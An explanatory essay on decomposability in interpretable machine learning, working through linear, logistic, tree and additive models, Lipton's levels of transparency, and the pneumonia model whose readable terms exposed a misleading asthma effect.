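# Decomposability: understanding a machine-learning model through its individual parts

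## What are the parts of a model, and how is each one read?

Many machine-learning models are too large for a person to hold in mind. Decomposability is supposed to let someone understand such a model one part at a time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) defines it as the property that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Whether a model can be understood this way depends on what kind of model it is, because different kinds have different parts.

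A trained model is a function that takes a list of features (input variables such as age or blood pressure) and returns a prediction, which may be a number, a probability or a class. The designer chooses the general form of the function, and a training algorithm sets the numbers inside it so that the predictions come close to the known answers in a collection of examples. Those numbers are fixed after training, so the same inputs always give the same output. A part, or component, is any piece of the function that has its own explanation. Linear regression, logistic regression, decision trees and additive models have parts with a standard reading.

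### Linear regression

Linear regression multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

y = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + bnxn

The intercept b0 is the prediction when every feature is zero. Each of the other numbers is the change in the prediction when its feature goes up by one unit and the other features stay the same.

LMU's *Extensions of Linear Regression Models*, a set of course slides from the University of Munich, contains a model of how many bicycles people rent in a day. For winter days it comes down to this:

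rentals = 3453.9 + 160.5 × temperature − 37.6 × humidity − 61.9 × wind speed + 4.9 × days since 2011

For a winter day 400 days into the data, with a temperature of 5 °C, a humidity of 60 and a wind speed of 10, temperature adds 802.5 rentals to the prediction and the date adds 1960 rentals, while humidity subtracts 2256 and wind subtracts 619. With the intercept, the prediction is about 3341. One more degree would raise it by 160.5, to about 3502, and the increase would be the same on a wet or windy day.

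A weight has units, here rentals per degree Celsius. If the temperatures were in Fahrenheit, the weight would shrink to about 89 and no prediction would change, so a weight's size means little without its units. The model's output has units too, and they are easier to forget. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, predicts hourly wages from a 1985 survey and finds a weight of 0.0547 for each year of education. The tutorial interprets this as an extra 0.0547 dollars an hour, but its code fits the model to the base-10 logarithm of the wage. Adding 0.0547 to that logarithm multiplies the wage by 10^0.0547, or about 1.13, so each extra year of education raises the predicted wage by about 13%.

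The phrase "all the other features stay the same" also matters. According to scikit-learn, a plot of wage against education alone shows a different quantity, because the other features vary along with education.

### Logistic regression

A weighted sum can come out at any value, including values below 0 and above 1, so it cannot serve directly as a probability. Logistic regression lets the sum predict the log-odds instead. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

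ln(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + ... + bnxn

To get back from the sum to a probability, one computes p = 1/(1 + exp(−sum)).

Suppose that 10% of the patients with some disease die of it. The odds of death are 0.1/0.9, and the log-odds are −2.197. If a patient has a feature whose term in the sum is +1.0, the total is −1.197, which converts to a probability of about 23%. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses this baseline to explain the scores of two hospital models, one for deaths from pneumonia and one for patients who return to hospital within 30 days. Both events happen to roughly one patient in ten, so a total above −2.2 means a higher risk than average, and a total of zero means a risk of 50%.

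The same +1.0 does different things to the probability depending on where it starts:

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after adding 1.0 | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −4.595 | −3.595 | 2.7% |
| 10% | −2.197 | −1.197 | 23.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| 90% | 2.197 | 3.197 | 96.1% |

The gain is less than 2 percentage points in the first row and 23 in the third, but adding 1.0 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. In general, increasing a feature with weight b by one unit multiplies the odds by exp(b) if the other features are unchanged.

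Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* describes a model that predicts whether a Chinstrap penguin is female. The weight for bill length is −0.53 per millimetre. Since exp(−0.53) is 0.59, each extra millimetre multiplies the odds of "female" by 0.59, and two extra millimetres multiply them by about 0.35. The intercept is 95.86, which corresponds to odds of about 4 × 10^41 that a light penguin is female if its bill and flippers have zero length. The model has only six numbers, but this one has no sensible interpretation unless zero stands for something realistic. Molnar suggests ignoring the intercept or rescaling the features so that zero does.

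### Decision trees

Each internal node of a decision tree tests one feature, usually by comparing it with a threshold, and the result determines which branch the case follows. *Decision Tree Explanations*, from the documentation of the PyXAI software library, defines the prediction as the label of the leaf the case reaches. In a tree that predicts a quantity, the leaf typically gives the average of that quantity for the training cases that reached it.

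A node in a decision tree is easy to put into words. Lipton's example is "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A path, the series of tests from the root to a leaf, is just as easy because AND connects its tests, as Molnar's chapter *Decision trees* explains.

The statistician Leo Breiman and three co-authors built a well-known small tree to identify heart-attack patients likely to die within 30 days. Hospital staff had recorded 19 variables for each patient, according to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, and the finished tree uses three of them. TIBCO's *Characteristics of Classification Trees*, a page from a software company's manual, gives the thresholds. The first test is whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was above 91. Take three patients for whom it was 110:

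- The first is 58 years old. The next test is whether age is over 62.5. It is not, and the tree predicts survival without looking at anything else.
- The second is 70, so a third test applies: does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat? This patient does not, and the tree again predicts survival.
- The third is 70 and does have sinus tachycardia. The tree predicts death within 30 days, by the path "pressure above 91 AND age over 62.5 AND sinus tachycardia".

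Unlike a weight, a node may apply to only some of the inputs. The weight on temperature in the winter bicycle model applies to every winter day, but the test for tachycardia applies only to patients who reach that node. A fast heartbeat therefore changes the prediction for the 70-year-olds but not for a 58-year-old. A reader can tell what the node tests by looking at it alone, but has to read the nodes above it to know which patients it applies to.

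### Additive models

An additive model keeps the sum of linear regression but gives up the straight lines:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

E[y] is the expected value of the target, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. It leaves E[y] unchanged when the target is a number and converts the probability to log-odds when the target is a class. Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every curve is a straight line.

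Statisticians have used these models since the 1980s, at first with smooth curves. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, brought them to machine learning as a compromise between linear models and models that nobody can read. They call a model interpretable if "users can understand the contribution of individual features in the model". This definition allows a single curve to be as complicated as needed, but it excludes models that combine features in complex ways, because a feature in such a model has no separate contribution to examine.

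One of Lou and colleagues' examples uses 10,000 artificial data points in which the target is the sum of six functions, one per feature, plus noise. The functions include a square, a square root, an exponential and a sine wave. The fitted model produces six plots, each showing one of the functions. Their other example uses real data on the strength of 1,030 samples of concrete. Strength rises almost in a straight line with the amount of cement, but it follows curves for water and for the age of the concrete. A linear model would have a single slope for each of those two, and they warn that such slopes would be misleading.

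The age curve in the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is an example of a shape function, with heights in log-odds. It is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, then climbs, slowly at first, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. The baseline risk of 10% is −2.197 in log-odds. If all the other terms add up to zero, a 45-year-old patient has a total of −2.197 − 0.27 = −2.467, which is a risk of 7.8%. An 86-year-old has a total of −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847, which is a risk of 13.6%. A single weight could not describe this curve, because an extra year of age adds nothing at 40 but a good deal at 75.

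Caruana and colleagues shift each term so that its average over the training patients is zero, then set b0 so that the average predicted probability matches the observed death rate. A positive height on a term's graph therefore means more risk than the baseline, and a negative height means less. The intercept describes the patients as a group, which avoids the problem of the penguin with no bill.

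The computer makes a prediction using only the arithmetic above. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, which documents an open-source version of the method, describes each shape function as a lookup table. The program looks up the entry for the patient's value on each feature and adds the entries together. The plots therefore show the calculation exactly.

The curves have to come from somewhere, and the training data contain only the totals. Nobody observes how much of a patient's risk came from age. The procedure that Lou and colleagues recommend is a form of gradient boosting, a technique that builds a model out of many small corrections:

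1. Set every shape function to zero.
2. Take the first feature. For each training example, compute the residual, the part of the target that the current sum of curves fails to predict.
3. Fit a very small decision tree that predicts the residual from this one feature, and add its output to the feature's curve.
4. Do the same for the second feature, with fresh residuals, and so on to the last.
5. Go back to the first feature, and repeat the cycle until the error on data kept out of the training stops falling.

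A tree with two to four leaves, the size that worked best in the experiments, splits one feature's range into two to four intervals and assigns a number to each. Its graph is a staircase with a few steps, and adding hundreds of these graphs together makes a detailed curve. Backfitting, an older method, also cycles through the features, but at each visit it replaces the feature's curve with a newly fitted one.

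Four plots of land are enough to follow the process by hand. The plot with neither fertiliser nor irrigation yields 10. Fertiliser alone gives 14, irrigation alone gives 12, and both together give 16. Subtracting the average, 13, leaves residuals of −3, +1, −1 and +3. These average −2 without fertiliser and +2 with it, so those two values become the fertiliser "curve". Subtracting them leaves −1, −1, +1 and +1, which average −1 without irrigation and +1 with it. Subtracting these values in turn leaves residuals of zero, so one cycle is enough to find that fertiliser adds 4 and irrigation adds 2.

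Real features overlap, so real models need many cycles, and the details of the procedure can affect the curves. InterpretML's software originally took the features strictly in turn, in very small steps, so that their order would not matter. According to the manual page for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the default settings since February 2024 also include "greedy" steps and some smoothing, which can improve accuracy but may produce different graphs from the same data. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reviews neural additive models, in which a separate small neural network computes each shape function. People read these curves in the same way.

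### Interactions and pair terms

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The model above cannot represent interactions, because changing x1 from a to b changes the sum by f1(b) − f1(a), which does not depend on any other feature.

The four plots show what happens when the data do contain an interaction. Let the plot with both treatments yield 20 instead of 16. Fertiliser now adds 4 on dry land and 8 on irrigated land. The same procedure starts from an average of 14 and arrives at −3 and +3 for fertiliser and −2 and +2 for irrigation:

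| Plot | Yield | Additive prediction | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Fertiliser only | 14 | 15 | −1 |
| Irrigation only | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Both | 20 | 19 | +1 |

Further cycles change nothing, because the leftovers average zero with and without fertiliser, and with and without irrigation. The model adds 6 for fertiliser on all land, which is the average of its actual effects, 4 on one kind of land and 8 on the other.

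Whether features interact depends on the scale. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example log(x1²x3) + x2x3. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the first part equals 2 log(x1) + log(x3), which is two separate curves, and only x2 and x3 interact. In the wage model, each year of education adds 13%, which is more money for a well-paid worker than for a badly paid one, but on the logarithmic scale it adds the same 0.0547 for everyone. Similarly, a term of +1.0 in an additive classifier is the same for all patients in log-odds, but it adds 13 percentage points to the risk of a patient who starts at 10% and 23 points for one who starts at 50%. An additive model therefore has no interactions on the scale where its terms add up, but it generally does have them on the scale of probabilities, which is the one most people care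 about.

The equation given earlier covered only the winter because the bicycle model has an interaction on its own scale. The full model includes terms that multiply temperature by season. One more degree means 160.5 more rentals in winter, 109.8 more in spring and 187.7 more in autumn, but 61.5 fewer in summer. The summer figure is the sum of two weights, 160.5 for temperature and −222.0 for temperature in summer, so someone who looked up only the first would get the direction wrong. According to LMU's slides, a single weight no longer gives the effect of a feature once that feature appears in several terms.

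Additive models can take in interactions through pair terms, each a function of two features:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Lou and colleagues argue that a model with two-feature terms is still intelligible because each of these terms can be drawn as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing how much the term adds. This 2013 standard requires only that each term can be plotted, so it is looser than the 2012 standard, which required that the reader understand what each feature contributes.

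They fit the single-feature curves first, then freeze them and fit the pairs to the remaining error, like the +1, −1, −1, +1 in the table. To find promising pairs quickly, their algorithm splits each feature's range once, which makes four regions, and averages the remaining error in each. It tries all split points and ranks the pairs by how much squared error the four averages remove at the best split points. The pneumonia data have 46 features, which make 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept ten pairs, so their model has 56 terms.

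One of the ten pair terms combines age with cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, as one would expect. Among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest and declines for patients who develop the disease later in life, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to the difference between childhood and adult cancers. The values on this heat map range from about −0.2 to +0.5, and a patient's value is added to the separate terms for age and for cancer. If the pair term adds 0.5 for a young patient with cancer, it more than cancels the −0.27 from the age curve, which on its own would suggest that youth protects this patient. To find out how age affects the prediction, a reader needs the age curve and every heat map with age on one axis, including another in the same model that pairs age with breathing rate.

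## What does decomposability require, and is it weaker than simulatability?

Anyone who can read a graph can read one of the 56 terms in the pneumonia model, but nobody can keep all 56 in mind. Lipton treats understanding the parts and understanding the whole as different kinds of transparency. His paper came out at a workshop in 2016 and again, with slight changes of wording, in the magazine *ACM Queue* in 2018. Both versions describe three levels:

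- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- Decomposability concerns the parts, each of which needs an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training. For linear regression one can prove that training reaches a unique solution (as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others). Deep neural networks come with no such guarantee.

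### The limit on size

In a talk about the paper, Lipton called decomposability a "relaxed" notion of transparency. It relaxes the limit on size. People have limited time and memory, so a model stops being simulatable once it grows large enough. Decomposability applies to one part at a time, so the number of parts doesn't matter.

Take a spam filter that applies logistic regression to the counts of 5,000 words. Each "invoice" in an email might add 0.4 to the log-odds of spam, and each "meeting" might subtract 0.3. Every weight has an explanation of this kind, and that would still be true with 50,000 words. But a person who spent ten seconds on each of the 5,000 terms would need almost 14 hours. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an early edition of Molnar's textbook, uses a similar example: nobody can hold the weights of a Naive Bayes classifier with hundreds of features in working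 memory, but a single weight is easy to understand. (Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within each class.)

The estimate of 14 hours is for a person who works through every term. A word that does not occur in an email contributes nothing, so an email with 80 different words needs only 80 terms, which take about 13 minutes. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The two differ most in decision trees. A full tree with 20 levels of tests has more than a million leaves, but each prediction takes only 20 tests. A doctor could follow one patient through the tree in a couple of minutes and still have little idea what it predicts for other patients.

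How large a simulatable model can be depends on how one interprets "reasonable". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2018 thesis on explanation methods, suggests a linear regression with at most two variables, or a tree with two levels of tests and four leaves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, counts decision trees as simulatable while allowing them up to six levels, and so up to 64 leaves.

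Part of this disagreement is about what simulatability requires a person to do. Lipton introduces it as the ability to "contemplate the entire model at once", then describes it as stepping through the calculations. Given printed plots of the pneumonia model, a patient person could look up 56 values and add them in perhaps ten minutes. That arguably satisfies the second description, but it is far from contemplating the entire model at once.

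Because size matters so much for simulatability, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. If they are large enough, he argues, they could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. Two such units are enough to control a staircase light with two switches, a and b, each of which is 0 (down) or 1 (up):

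h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

light = h1 − 2 × h2

With one switch up, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the light is on. With both up, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the light is off. A person can check all four cases in a minute, which is not true of a tree with a million leaves. The units also have meanings, since h1 counts the switches that are up and h2 is 1 only when both are.

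This supports Lipton's claim about compact networks, but few networks in use are compact. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter from a newer edition of Molnar's textbook, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. The claim is also about the whole model, and a tree with a million leaves may be too large to simulate even though every test in it is clear.

### Does simulatability imply decomposability?

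*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, treats decomposability as a weaker requirement than simulatability, so every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In this scheme, a small decision tree is simulatable. When the tree grows too large for people to evaluate as a whole, it is decomposable but no longer simulatable. If it grows further and uses complex relations between features, it is only algorithmically transparent.

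Lipton's definitions do not imply this nesting. Suppose a bank removes the column names from its data before handing them over, and an analyst fits this model:

score = 2 + 3 × V1 − V2 + 0.5 × V3

For a customer with the values 4, 6 and 10, the score is 2 + 12 − 6 + 5 = 13. The calculation takes a few seconds, so the model is simulatable. But people outside the bank don't know what V1 is, so they can't explain what the 3 means. The model is not decomposable, because Lipton requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable, which excludes anonymous features and some highly engineered ones.

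Lipton also treats the two properties as separate when he discusses linear models. He writes that these models lose simulatability when they have too many dimensions and lose decomposability when their features are heavily engineered. Because the causes differ, a model can lose one property and keep the other.

A defender of the nested scheme can reply that the bank's model was never simulatable in the relevant sense. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues expect a simulatable tree to have features whose meaning is easy to understand, and a simulatable linear model to have readable predictors. If the definition includes understandable inputs, the bank's model is not a counterexample. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) give this reading some support in *Interpretable machine learning*, where they ask that a person be able to "internally simulate and reason about" the entire decision process, which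 is hard to do with an input like V1.

The reply works, but it puts two requirements under one name. If a model fails, one would want to know whether it is too long or its inputs are obscure, because the remedies differ. Removing features makes a model shorter but does nothing to explain V1. The broader definition also makes simulatability harder to test. An experimenter could no longer just ask people to compute the output, since they would get the bank's score right without knowing what any of it meant. (For decomposability, *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no prescribed way to measure it at all.)

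A more modest claim is that readable parts usually help. *NeurCAM* (2024), a paper on interpretable clustering, says that a model often needs to be sparse (have few non-zero parameters) and modular before a person can recreate its predictions. This is plausible and consistent with the bank's model.

The nested scheme also depends on a different notion of algorithmic transparency from Lipton's. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it mainly as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output, and they require that mathematical analysis can fully explore the model. Lipton's notion concerns the training, and a person can work through a finished model without learning anything about how it was trained. For example, an electrician could write down the weights of the staircase network by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, could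 find the same weights from one random starting point and get stuck on worse ones from another. The network with those weights is equally easy to follow whether they were written by hand or found by training.

So Lipton's three properties can come apart:

| Model | Can a person work through it? | Does each part have a plain meaning? | Is training known to reach a unique solution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
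| Winter bicycle model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear regression on V1, V2 and V3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spam filter with 5,000 words | Not in full | Yes | Yes, with a standard penalty on large weights |
| Staircase network, trained by gradient descent | Yes | Yes | No |

Decomposability is weaker than simulatability in that it does not limit the model's size, but stronger in that it requires the parts to mean something.

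### Some parts or all of them, alone or in context

Murdoch and colleagues propose a similar criterion, modularity. They call a model modular if a person can interpret "a meaningful portion(s) of its prediction-making process" independently. This is weaker than Lipton's requirement, because a portion is enough. They also treat modularity as a matter of degree and count some neural networks as partly modular, such as those with attention, a mechanism that sets how much each piece of the input counts. Such a network would fail Lipton's test, because most of its weights have no plain meaning.

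The word "independently" makes this requirement stricter than Lipton's, though. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce a list of seven rules for the risk of a stroke within a year of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The rules were learned from the records of 12,586 patients. They present the list as an example of simulatability, and it is easy to use because the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. The first rule gives a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with hemiplegia, a paralysis of one side of the body. The sixth gives a risk of 4.6% to patients aged 70 or under.

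Each rule is in plain language, as Lipton's criterion requires. But someone who read only the sixth rule would give a paralysed 65-year-old a risk of 4.6% instead of the list's 58.9%, because the rule's full meaning is "aged 70 or under, and none of the five rules above applies". This is a minor problem with seven rules. *Methods Overview* correctly points out that one can still inspect individual rules in a huge decision list, but the full meaning of rule 900 includes the condition that none of the 899 rules before it applies. As with the nodes of a tree, each rule stays easy to read as the list grows, but it gets harder to know when the rule applies.

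Molnar's early edition has a category called global interpretability on a modular level. The 2018 thesis equates it with decomposability, but *Scope of Interpretability* frames it as the question of how parts of the model influence predictions, which involves more than what each part means. For linear models, the chapter lists two interpretable parts, the weights and the distribution of the features. The distribution matters because a weight of 160.5 rentals per degree has a large influence in a city where the temperature swings by 20 degrees over the winter and almost none where it barely changes. Molnar also warns that the interpretation of each weight is "interlocked" with the others. The newer edition replaces the category with a broader one, "parts of the model are interpretable", which, like modularity, does not require every part to be interpretable.

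Billa and colleagues take their three levels from Lipton and from a paper by Molnar and others, but they define decomposability as the possibility of analysing individual components independently, which is closer to modularity. They then give each method one main level:

| Main level | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Simulatability | Decision trees; symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula |
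| Decomposability | Linear and logistic regression, including versions with penalties or polynomial terms; additive models |
| Algorithmic transparency | Naive Bayes; k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases |

This is reasonable as a rough guide to what each method is good for, but it works less well as a classification of models, because simulatability and decomposability belong to a particular trained model with particular inputs. A linear regression on three clear features has the label "decomposable", although anyone can compute it by hand. Polynomial regression has the same label, yet with 20 features and terms up to the third degree, it starts with 1,770 terms besides the intercept. The training method sets some of them to zero, but Billa and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in terms reduces transparency. Naive Bayes is Molnar's example of a model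 with readable parts, and Billa and colleagues agree that one can assess each feature's contribution directly, yet they classify it under algorithmic transparency. Barredo Arrieta's scheme accounts better for differences between trained models, since it lets a tree change level as it grows.

### How the parts combine

Engineers and philosophers were asking how well systems divide into parts decades before Lipton. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building with well-insulated outer walls, in which much more heat passes through the thin partitions between cubicles in the same room than through the walls between rooms.

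Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. For every degree of difference, a cubicle's temperature moves towards that of the other cubicle in its room at 1 degree an hour, and towards that of each cubicle in the other room at 0.01 degrees an hour. One room's cubicles start at 24 and 20 °C, and the other's at 14 and 10 °C. After two hours, the difference within each room has shrunk from 4 degrees to less than 0.1, but the rooms' average temperatures still differ by 9.2 degrees. Even after two days, they differ by about 1.5 degrees.

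Over the next ten minutes, a cubicle's temperature is almost unaffected by the other room. Over several days the other room does matter, but only through its average temperature. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its subsystems behave almost independently in the short run and each depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run. He thought this structure helps people understand complex systems, because they can study one subsystem without knowing the details of the rest.

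Despite their similar names, Simon's criterion is about how strongly the parts interact, while Lipton's is about what the parts mean. A system could therefore satisfy Simon's even if nobody had a name for any of its parts, and a model can satisfy Lipton's even if its parts interact strongly. In the pneumonia model, the heat map for age and cancer spans about 0.7 in log-odds, and the age curve spans about 0.6 up to age 86. The interaction is as large as the effect of age alone, so the two features are far from separate in Simon's sense, although both plots are easy to read.

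The philosopher William Wimsatt asked when a whole is nothing more than an aggregate of its parts, as the mass of a pile of stones is for most purposes. In *Aggregativity* (1997) he gave four conditions, which in simplified form are:

- Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, leaves the property of the whole unchanged.
- Adding or removing parts changes the property in amount but not in kind.
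- Taking the whole apart and regrouping the pieces leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither reinforce nor inhibit one another.

The winter bicycle model meets all four if its parts are the terms it adds up. The order of the terms doesn't affect the total. Leaving out the wind term changes the prediction, but the result is still a predicted number of rentals. Adding the three weather terms together first gives the same total. No term changes the size of another.

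The full-year model still adds up its terms, but it is no longer an aggregate of its features, because the contribution of temperature depends on the season. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are an aggregate of the terms, but the probability is not, because the same term changes the probability by different amounts for different patients. So whether a model is an aggregate depends on what we count as a part and which output we want to explain.

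Someone can understand every node of a decision tree and still not know what the tree predicts. Among heart-attack patients whose blood pressure stayed above 91, Breiman's tree predicts death only for those who are over 62.5 and have sinus tachycardia. Another tree could use the same two tests but predict death if either answer is yes. For a 70-year-old with a normal heartbeat or a 58-year-old with tachycardia, Breiman's tree predicts survival and the other tree predicts death. A list of the tests and their explanations would be identical for both trees.

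Lipton's criterion includes calculations, and the "and" or "or" that joins the tests is a calculation, so the criterion arguably covers this difference when there are only two tests. But it requires an intuitive explanation only of each calculation, not of what thousands of them do together. "Intuitive" presumably means that the explanation should say what the result of a step stands for, as "the number of switches that are up" does for h1. If an explanation in terms of arithmetic were enough, every neural network would come close to passing, because its calculations are mostly multiplications and additions. Even under the stricter reading, one examines the steps one by one.

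A random forest might combine the votes of 500 decision trees, each with 100 tests like "is the patient over 62.5?". Each of the 50,000 tests is as plain as Lipton's example about blood pressure, and so is the counting of votes. The forest therefore seems to be decomposable by the wording of his criterion. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead hold that combining trees in an ensemble destroys every form of transparency. But each test is as readable as it was before the trees were combined.

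## What can be done with readable parts when the whole is too large to simulate?

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would predict each patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Treating low-risk patients at home would save money and be safer for them, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients.

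### The asthma term

Caruana and colleagues explain the decision with an if-then rule learned by another system in the project, which gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used this rule to decide admissions would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

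The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data or removing the asthma feature, but they were more worried about problems they didn't know of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for example, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

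This choice reduced accuracy somewhat, which the researchers measured by AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On another, the gap was about 0.02.

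Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used this other dataset to train the additive model with 46 features and 56 terms. The data cover 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the remaining 4,352. These are the AUCs on the test patients, together with those for the larger model that predicts returns to hospital:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
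| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, another ensemble | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of pneumonia patients, the additive model with pairwise terms would rank about 12 more pairs correctly than the random forest. The difference is small, and the table has no error bars. The table also omits the 1990s neural network, but an advantage of 0.02 over logistic regression would put that network at about 0.86, roughly level with the additive model.

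The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, but this time it was visible on one of the 56 graphs. Two other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, which the researchers on the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier and more aggressive care.

Such problems do not show up in the AUC. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that gives asthmatics a low risk ranks them correctly, which raises its AUC. Someone has to look at the term and know how hospitals treat asthmatics to see that it is dangerous.

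The graphs can also raise questions about medical practice. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance and activity at around 65, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they admit the second jump could be an artefact. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, from November 2025, uses the same kind of model to study the thresholds at which doctors start treatment, partly because curves built from trees can show sudden jumps that smoother curves miss.

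### Reading 4,456 terms one patient at a time

A doctor can look through 56 graphs in an afternoon. The readmission model has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, so simulating it is hardly more practical than simulating the spam filter with 5,000 words. Caruana and colleagues instead take one patient and sort the terms by how much each adds to that patient's log-odds. The sorting is exact because each term contributes one number per patient.

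One patient has a predicted risk of 93.3%. The four largest terms are for the patient's hospital stays: 40 in total (+0.31), 19 in the last year (+0.30), 10 in the last six months (+0.28) and 4 in the last three months (+0.21). The next two are for large doses of amoxicillin, an antibiotic (+0.20), and verapamil, which treats high blood pressure and angina (+0.19). Caruana and colleagues infer that the patient has an infection that may not be responding to antibiotics, and probably also has heart disease.

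Another patient has almost the same risk, 92.6%, for different reasons. The six largest terms are all for drugs, including chemotherapy drugs, steroids and a treatment for nausea. Caruana and colleagues take the doses as a sign of aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that may not be responding well. This explanation comes from people reading the model, which has learned only that such doses go along with readmission.

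For the first patient, the six terms add up to 1.49. The log-odds have to rise by about 4.95 to get from the average risk of 8.9% to 93.3%, so the other 4,450 terms supply 70% of the increase. Caruana and colleagues write that the number of relevant terms per patient is often below 100, which is few enough for an expert to read but many more than six.

### How to remove a term

The additive form also makes it possible to change one part of the model and leave the rest alone. Suppose that two of ten training patients have asthma, and that the asthma term is −0.50 for them and 0 for the other eight. Removing it takes three steps:

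1. Average the term over the ten patients. The result is −0.10.
2. Subtract this average from the term and add it to the intercept. The term is now −0.40 for asthmatics and +0.10 for the others, and the intercept is 0.10 lower. Every prediction is the same as before.
3. Set the term to zero for everyone. The log-odds rise by 0.40 for the two asthmatics and fall by 0.10 for the other eight, so the average stays the same.

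Without the second step, deleting the term would raise the asthmatics' log-odds by 0.50 and leave the others unchanged. The average log-odds would rise by 0.10, and the model would overestimate the risk of the group as a whole. So centring, which makes the graphs easier to read, also lets Caruana and colleagues remove any term "without introducing bias to the predictions".

This is strictly true only of the log-odds. If the intercept after centring corresponds to a risk of 10% and all other terms are zero, the average probability in the example is 10.1% before the deletion and 10.0% after it. The difference is usually small, but it can add up if someone deletes many large terms.

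After the deletion, the model treats asthma as having no effect on risk. That is probably still too optimistic, since Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not in hospital. An expert could redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but it is hard to tell from the data by how much, because hospitals treated almost all asthmatics intensively.

Even with a neural network, the hospital could make a crude version of this edit by entering "no asthma" for every patient. The main advantage of readable terms in this case is therefore that they help people find the problem, which fits the reasoning of the researchers in the 1990s. Readable terms also make finer edits much easier, such as changing the age curve only for patients over 100.

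### What removal leaves behind

Deleting the asthma term does not correct the terms for related conditions. The pneumonia data have separate features for chronic lung disease and for wheezing, and many people with asthma have one or both. If an asthmatic patient also has chronic lung disease, the model still lowers the predicted risk because of the lung disease. Any pair term that includes asthma would also need to be deleted.

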